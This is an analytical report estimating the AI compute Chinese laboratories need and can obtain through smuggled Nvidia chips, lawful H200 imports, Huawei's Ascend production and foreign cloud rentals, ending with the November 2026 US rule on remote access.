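| Stock at the end of 2026, in H100e | 92,000 | 1.5 million | 7.0 million |
| Stock at the end of 2027, in H100e | 229,000 | 3.8 million | 21 million |
| **Needed during 2026, in H100e** | 55,000 | 920,000 | 5.2 million |
| **Needed during 2027, in H100e** | 137,000 | 2.3 million | 14 million |
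| The same for 2026, in B200s or B300s | 22,000 | 370,000 | 2.1 million |
| The same for 2027, in B200s or B300s | 55,000 | 920,000 | 5.6 million |

The high figure is about 100 times the low one. Most of this gap comes from differences in the laboratory's goal, so better data on chips or utilisation would narrow it only a little.

In the low case, the old threshold of 25,000 chips still works for 2026 if all of them are B200s or B300s (about 62,500 H100e), but it would meet less than half of the need in 2027. The laboratory's final run in 2026, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 56,000 H100e for 90 days, or four fifths of its R&D chips. It would have to stop most experiments for three months or accept a longer run.

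The central figures assume that final training runs use 15% of a laboratory's R&D compute, and they are sensitive to that share. Using OpenAI's share of 9.6% raises the 2026 requirement from 920,000 H100e to 1.4 million, while using MiniMax's 22.6% lowers it to about 610,000. Epoch AI's lower estimate of Grok 4's chip-hours would put the requirement at 560,000.

The assumed growth rate affects the estimate even more. If the laboratory's stock had to grow fivefold each year, in line with the trend in training compute, the central estimate of its need would be 2.4 million H100e in 2026 and 12 million in 2027. If leading laboratories' stocks had stopped growing after 2025, the central estimate would be only about 150,000 H100e a year, all to replace worn-out chips.

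Cost would also be a serious obstacle. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Amazon site in Indiana at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each. At that rate, the 2026 additions would cost about $2.8 billion in the low case and $46 billion in the central case, not counting any premium for smuggled chips.

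## How many chips have been smuggled

Published estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China are extrapolated from a small number of news reports and criminal cases, and one ranges from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. The estimates are still useful because even the lower ones for recent years are well above what researchers expected in 2023.

### The 2023 forecast

Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. For 2025 they forecast 5,500 chips, with a range of 150 to 200,000, if Chinese actors aimed for large-scale smuggling and the United States took no new countermeasures. In the same forecast, they gave a 20% chance that the number would exceed 25,000.

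The forecast for 2025 now looks far too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of its range. Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 110,000 is more than four times the 25,000 that Grunewald and Aird considered unlikely. Similarly, in October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They later estimated that the true number was about 140,000.

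This is partly because Grunewald and Aird published shortly before the United States banned the A800 and H800, and they expected little large-scale smuggling until Nvidia's next generation came out. They also lowered their forecast because they thought smuggling is generally harder in practice than it looks from afar, but it seems to have been easier for AI chips.

### The estimate for 2024

The CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is based on a model of two routes, set out in the appendix to Grunewald and Fist's paper. Epoch AI reused the model of the first route. It describes the CNAS estimate as the number of vendors multiplied by the volume each one sells, which is only part of the method.

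On the first route, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them to vendors in China. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors advertising banned chips in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Because these ranges are so wide, the geometric mean is a suitable midpoint, and it gives about 76 vendors selling 1,560 chips a year each, or some 118,000 chips a year in total.

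On the second route, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sends 40% to 99% of them on to China, keeping the rest so that its data centres look real. The middle values of these ranges give about 60,000 smuggled chips.

Grunewald and Fist then combined the routes by probability, giving a 75% chance that only the first was in use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain number, and the median result was about 140,000 chips.

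The weakest number is the volume per vendor. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, but they used this as the bottom of their range. They argued that some reported single orders ran to 2,000 chips or more and that reporters may have missed the largest operations. Assuming higher volumes is reasonable, but it raises the estimate a great deal. At 200 chips each, 76 vendors would have sold only about 15,000 chips.

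Other evidence makes 15,000 look too low. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single chips. Only some of the sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. If every listing had the average stock, sellers held about 98,000 chips in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake and few details on stock were available, so this is weak evidence for the 98,000 figure. The founder of a Chinese start-up separately guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

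Prices also suggest that many chips got through. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks, not months. China is so short of chips that sellers could have charged far more if only a few had been getting through. Reported mark-ups vary, though. One seller on Epoch AI's list got $230 million for chips worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price, and another got roughly double for chips worth $50 million.

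The CNAS paper gives its estimate for 2024 with two different levels of confidence. In one place it says that the reporting "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, and in another it says only that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not. The second statement fits the model better.

### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It assumed the 2024 chips were mostly H100s and H200s, so it counted them as 140,000 H100e. Working from the same CNAS model, Epoch AI counts about a third of the chips as slower A100s and gets 103,000 H100e.

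ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. It expected smuggling to grow because B200s were now available and the H20 ban had cut off a legal supply. The two years together come to 452,000 H100e.

The median for 2025 was 240,000 until American prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, described below. ChinaTalk responded by raising the lower bound of its model, which raised the median by 30%. (Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, which must be a mistake for 2026, because the charges date from March 2026.) The estimate will probably change again, since a single news story changed it this much.

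### Epoch AI's list of cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed so far. It averages two separate estimates of the total number of smuggled chips, one based on chips leaving lawful supply and the other on chips on sale in China.

The first starts with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Legal status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | American charges against three people |
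| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | American criminal investigation, no charges announced |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | about 18,000 | Varies |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

(The rows don't quite add up because of rounding.) The list leaves out attempts known to have failed. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the computing power listed, so the total depends mostly on what happened in those two cases.

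Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company ordered the servers, that they passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, and that the conspirators used repackaging, misleading documents and dummy servers to hide where the real servers went. Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not proved the allegations in court. Singapore said on November 13, 2026 that it was also investigating and that the company had given only limited cooperation. Supermicro says it has been responsive.

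The indictment gives details of arrival in China for only part of this hardware. It alleges that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025, which would be about 29,000 H100e at the average price in the case. For the rest, it alleges that the Southeast Asian buyer could not store or use so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as smuggled.

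Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The evidence against Megaspeed is this gap of about 50,000 chips. Epoch AI treats them as possibly smuggled and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

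Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges against Megaspeed or its chief executive.

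Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, the prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left Malaysia. Megaspeed said on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to fully inventory its chips. If the firm publishes the results, they could change Epoch AI's estimate more than any other document now expected.

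**Aperia.** The third case can now be roughly checked. In November 2026 Singapore charged a man with senior roles at two companies over their purchase of 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips, fairly close to the 10,000 on Epoch AI's list. These charges are also unproven.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first reduces the list to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%. This reduction is in addition to the separate allowances for Supermicro and Megaspeed.

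Epoch AI's report then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that reporters and investigators have found about a quarter of the computing power diverted to China. The range around that median is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The medians are almost the same (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy matters only for the low end of the smuggling estimate.

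The estimate of a quarter comes from comparisons with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better guides than drug smuggling because chip smugglers leave a paper trail. An investigator who catches a company with false invoices can go through its books and find earlier shipments, whereas catching a drug courier reveals only one shipment.

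Using the middle values, three quarters of the Supermicro hardware is 106,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's missing chips is about 56,000, and the other ten cases add 28,000, for a total of about 190,000. Multiplying by 80% to account for accuracy leaves 152,000, and dividing by 25% to account for detection gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

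Nearly all of that range comes from the detection rate. The last column below shows the effect on the final estimate, by taking the plain average of this result and the 700,000 H100e that Epoch AI gets from sellers in China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Estimate from known cases, in H100e | Averaged with the estimate from sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 650,000 |
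| 60% | 250,000 | 480,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 440,000 |

Epoch AI gives more weight to the known cases than to the sellers but does not publish the weights, so the true effect on its total is somewhat larger than the figure in the last column.

The estimate also depends considerably on whether Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Assuming a 25% detection rate, the estimate from known cases is about 430,000 H100e if none of them did and 780,000 if all of them did.

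Dividing by 25% probably makes the estimate too high, because it assumes that large operations are as easy to miss as small ones. It implies that the undetected cases add up to several more the size of Supermicro's. An operation that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers leaves more invoices, needs more accomplices and attracts more attention than one that moves a few servers. If investigators had already found all the very large cases and a quarter of the smaller ones, the total would be only about 220,000 H100e.

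But investigators find big cases late. The alleged Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 became public with the March 2026 indictment. A month before the indictment, Epoch AI's list would have totaled about half what it does now. In October 2026, after Epoch AI had finished its list, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the average price in the Supermicro case, those servers would amount to about 17,000 H100e, more than any case on the list except the two largest. So it seems unlikely that 80% of the smuggling had come to light by April 2026.

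There are also few people looking for smuggled chips. BIS spent about $55 million on all export enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate in China.

### The estimate from sellers in China

Epoch AI's other estimate uses CNAS's first method. It assumes the same range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer reporters were counting vendors. The volume per vendor is again about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

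Epoch AI raises that ceiling to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the United States had banned exports of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers got more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million of that. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips. Gate of the Era's share would then be about 9,600 chips, or 38,000 a year at the same rate.

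CNAS drew one average volume and applied it to every vendor, so all the vendors were tiny in some runs of the model and huge in others. This overstates the uncertainty in the total. Drawing a separate volume for each vendor greatly understates it, because high and low draws cancel out. In Epoch AI's version, all vendors share good and bad years, but each also varies on its own.

Some laboratories may also arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Every diversion case Epoch AI knew of went through middlemen, so it assumes that vendors and brokers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

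### Averaging the two

The simulation takes one draw from each estimate, averages them and repeats this many times. The median of the averages is 663,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 294,000 to 1.59 million:

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
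| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Total H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

(The yearly figures don't add up to the totals. Medians of skewed estimates generally don't, and the 452,000 also uses ChinaTalk's higher figure for 2024.)

By Epoch AI's medians, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled, mostly because the chips were better. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the Financial Times described as both the most sought-after and the most widely available on the Chinese market. Epoch AI's quarterly figures rise steadily through 2024 because it assumed that smuggling followed Nvidia's production of H100s and divided the year's total accordingly.

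The bottom of the final range, 294,000 H100e, may be too high. It is above the bottom of both estimates that went into it (180,000 and 230,000) because averaging usually combines a very low draw from one estimate with an ordinary draw from the other. This assumes that the estimates' errors are independent, but both rely heavily on the same newspapers, and five of the 12 known cases appear in both. If reporters exaggerated the trade, both estimates are too high, and the bottom of the range should be lower. Similarly, the top is too low if reporters missed most of the trade.

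The estimates by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based half its model on the CNAS method.

### Trade records

Trade statistics can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on reporters or prosecutors. When one country ships goods to another, both record the value. A smuggler has to disguise banned servers when they leave Malaysia, but the buyer has much less reason to hide them when they arrive in China, because China doesn't forbid them.

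In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling.

A seizure in June 2026 shows how such a gap could arise. Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The paperwork described them as ordinary computer components. If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded an export of parts, while the destination country might have recorded an import of servers.

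At the average price in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. If the Chinese importers declared resale prices, which can be twice as high, it could buy as few as 90,000. Smuggling through Malaysia would then account for roughly a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's median for those two years. That share is plausible for one route among several, and it makes totals near the bottom of Epoch AI's range harder to believe. It can't confirm the median, because nobody has done the same calculation for every other transit country. Trade records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, for instance when goods change ships in a third port and the two governments list different trading partners.

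Imports into Malaysia are harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That category covers many ordinary computers as well as AI servers. Malaysia was also building large data centres of its own, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before a planned American rule took effect.

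Researchers who search trade records for restricted chips by name find very few. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy perhaps 300 H100s at the original retail price. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found only six shipments. These searches find only shipments declared under the real product name, so their small totals are almost useless for estimating how many chips have been smuggled.

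C4ADS also went through Chinese government procurement records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, usually as part of much larger contracts. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The number is again small, but notably, public institutions listed banned chips in their official records.

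An official Chinese figure offers a check on Epoch AI's estimates of lawful and smuggled chips, which add up to about 1.8 million H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's total. If it means 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for lawful chips alone. Even the closer match could be a coincidence, because officials may have left out smuggled chips or included hardware that Epoch AI ignores.

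### The flow in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI describes the future direction of smuggling as unclear. The best-known figures that include 2026 don't show whether smuggling is rising or falling. IFP's figure of 276,000 chips is an assumption, and it almost equals Epoch AI's median for 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled hardware, which converts to between 1.1 and 3.75 million H100e, is a total for several years. Subtracting Epoch AI's median for the years through 2025 would leave 440,000 to 3.1 million H100e for 2026. But if SemiAnalysis's total is right, Epoch AI's estimate for the earlier years may also be too low.

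Enforcement has become stricter. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Singapore's case over Aperia has grown to five people and six companies. Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips since July 2025, and the World Trade Organization's register of trade restrictions, WTO (2026), lists the rule as current.

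How much this reduced the flow depends on the detection rate. The Supermicro and Megaspeed channels, if they were used for smuggling, have presumably closed. If the known cases made up 80% of all smuggling, losing the largest of them would have cut the flow sharply. If they made up a quarter, at least three quarters of the trade went through smugglers who haven't been caught, and they could have taken over some of the lost business.

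Seizures are too rare to show whether smuggling is rising or falling. At eight chips each, the 72 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur held 576 chips. If smugglers moved as many chips in 2026 as in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, they moved more than that in an average day. The seizure does suggest that people were still trying to smuggle chips in June.

The United States has allowed sales of H200s under licence since January 2026, which should reduce the incentive to smuggle that chip. But Blackwells, which black-market buyers already favoured in 2025, remain banned. According to Epoch AI, the end of the H20 ban in July 2025 seemed at first to weaken the black market, but it is unclear whether buyers went back to smugglers after China restricted H20 imports.

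The total computing power of smuggled chips could have grown in 2026 even if the number of chips did not. If they were all B200s or B300s, half as many chips as in 2025 would provide 350,000 H100e, and the same number would provide 700,000. If smuggling had kept pace with world sales, about 1.65 times as many chips would provide about 1.2 million H100e. Only the first figure is below Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025, so a fall in computing power would have required a fairly successful crackdown.

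Better evidence about smuggling in 2026 will probably take a year or two to arrive. Aperia's alleged sales ended in February 2025, and Singapore brought its first charges against the company in July 2026. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had not charged anyone by mid-November 2026. The cases that became public in 2026 mostly concern chips that moved in 2024 and 2025, so the recent arrests are better evidence about those years than about 2026.

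## What other computing power China can use

A smuggled chip matters more to a country that can get few others. Another 5,000 chips increase a laboratory's computing power by half if it has 10,000, but by only 5% if it has 100,000. A laboratory short of chips also gives new ones to its most important training runs, while a well-supplied one may use them for minor experiments.

Prices on the unofficial Chinese market suggest that chips became scarcer in 2026. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, around three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so eight would cost about $320,000.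 Even allowing for the rest of the server, that mark-up is far above the one and a half to two times that smuggled chips used to fetch. The prices come from one anonymous source, and they could reflect either fewer chips getting through or demand growing faster than supply.

### Lawful imports before the H200

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers lawfully acquired about 460,000 H100e of foreign AI chips through 2025, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000:

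| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD's MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The H20s provide nearly half of this computing power, and labs mostly want them for inference. Apart from AMD's MI308X, the rest dates from 2023 or earlier, and some of it is near the end of its working life. So China's legal supply of good training chips was small and ageing when President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025.

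### The H200

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power that year than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Besides the laboratory tests and the 50% cap on volume, American licences came with a 25% tariff, screening by the Chinese buyers, and a requirement that exports not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, or 100,000 according to later reports. Across ten companies,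 either limit roughly fits the total in Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, which reports approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026.

Very few H200s reached mainland China, because Beijing held up the imports. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each by August. Together, that is about 5% of the 400,000 or more chips that the two companies and Alibaba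 had permission to buy in January, although the article gives the share as 2.5%.

By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA. If "several" means three to six, that is 30,000 to 60,000 chips. Intermediaries also brought in small quantities. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

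Another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to bring them into the mainland. Hong Kong has too little data centre capacity to make much use of them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 500,000 H200s in servers would draw about 625 megawatts before cooling, while all 47 of the city's data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts. A new cluster of data centres should ease the shortage, but not until 2029.

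Nvidia may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong. It reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to only about 80,000 chips. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China, without explaining why.

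The chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Beijing could therefore roughly match two years of smuggling by letting them in. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to accept H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, probably to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, but Beijing kept most of those out too. Beijing now seems more likely to be refusing chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, although it may also be holding out for Blackwells.

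ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion, about twice what China spent on H20s. McGuire puts the ordinary limit for exports to China at about a ninth of an H200's processing power. If the cards stay within that limit, three million of them would amount to at most 330,000 H100e. The limit may be looser for cards that Nvidia doesn't market for data centres.

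### Chinese chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China's own chipmakers had supplied about 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of these, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head about 70,000, and Cambricon 44,000. Smaller producers supplied the rest.

Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Without HBM, a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (single pieces of silicon) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Chinese companies have only just begun to make HBM in volume, and the United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024.

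Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It works this out from the memory Huawei can get:

| Chip | Number | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
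| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

(The last column uses about half an H100 for each 950, as Epoch AI does, and ChinaTalk's 0.77 for each 910C. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e.)

About two fifths of this computing power depends on foreign memory. Some of that memory is smuggled, but estimates of chip smuggling don't include it because it enters China as a component. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100e a year by 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China supplies would raise that to about 11%, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion.

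McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 from the two companies' published plans. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected, it would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His central assumption of one million chips in 2026 gives less than 3%. Epoch AI's later estimate is halfway between his two production figures for 2026 and comes to just under 4%. By that estimate, Huawei has made more chips than McGuire assumed, but it is still falling behind because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

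Huawei's chips add less training capacity than these figures suggest. The 950PR, which makes up more than two fifths of Huawei's 2026 output, is poorly suited to training because Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text. The 910C is better, but DeepSeek researchers found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 77% expected from its specifications. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips in 2025 failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

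The shortage seems severe even for leading laboratories. Tom's Hardware describes a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript, which also gives Huawei's capacity for 2026 as about 750,000 chips, half Epoch AI's estimate. Liang may have left out the 950PR, since Epoch AI's figure for all the other chips is also 750,000.

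Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* is more optimistic about Chinese chips, saying they already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. That could well be true of smaller models and later stages of training, but only a published frontier-size training run on Ascend chips would show that they can replace smuggled Blackwells.

### Chips made abroad through intermediaries

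Some of Huawei's "domestic" chips contain processors made in Taiwan. McGuire writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. American rules barred Huawei from ordering these dies, so it used intermediaries.

Those dies could account for every 910B and 910C in ChinaTalk's count. The count includes 650,000 of the 910C, which has two dies, and 600,000 of the 910B, which has one, so together they would take 1.9 million dies. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the Ascend 910s. If so, most of China's existing stock of domestically designed computing power came from a single breach of the controls, and Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can make alone.

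The United States tightened its rules on foreign chip factories in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), factories now have fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as exempt from the controls, and whether they need a licence depends partly on where the chip's designer is headquartered. This should make another order of that size harder to hide, although intermediaries could still lie about who designed the chip.

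### Renting chips abroad

Renting has probably given Chinese companies more computing power than any other source. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about a million H100e in other countries (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers have also reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

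King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure includes only deals that journalists and companies have made public. For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out leaves 16 million, removing those that American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers leaves about 9 million.

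So 9 million is roughly the total that was available to rent, and China could have used all of it only if there had been no other customers. King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of her range. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and King knows of none that reports this to the American government.

A few large deals probably make up much of the total. Citing SemiAnalysis, Grunewald expected a cluster in Southeast Asia that ByteDance rents from the American company Oracle to reach the computing power of about 250,000 B300s in the summer of 2026. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that cluster would have 625,000 H100e, almost as much as King's lower figure.

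Chinese companies seem able to train large models on chips they rent abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. This objection seems weak, because the chips that need to exchange results can all be in the same data centre, and engineers in Beijing only have to send the data and collect the finished model. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out.

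### The November 2026 rule on renting

For years, American law did not restrict most of this renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to close this gap, effective November 19. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

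A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 54 days, and with 758 H800s it would have taken almost five months. Companies can therefore still rent enough computing power below the threshold for experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

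Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that file reports.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping and social media sites. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and a data centre operator may struggle to check that a customer isn't also training language models on the same chips. BIS will review licence applications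 case by case and could approve many of them.

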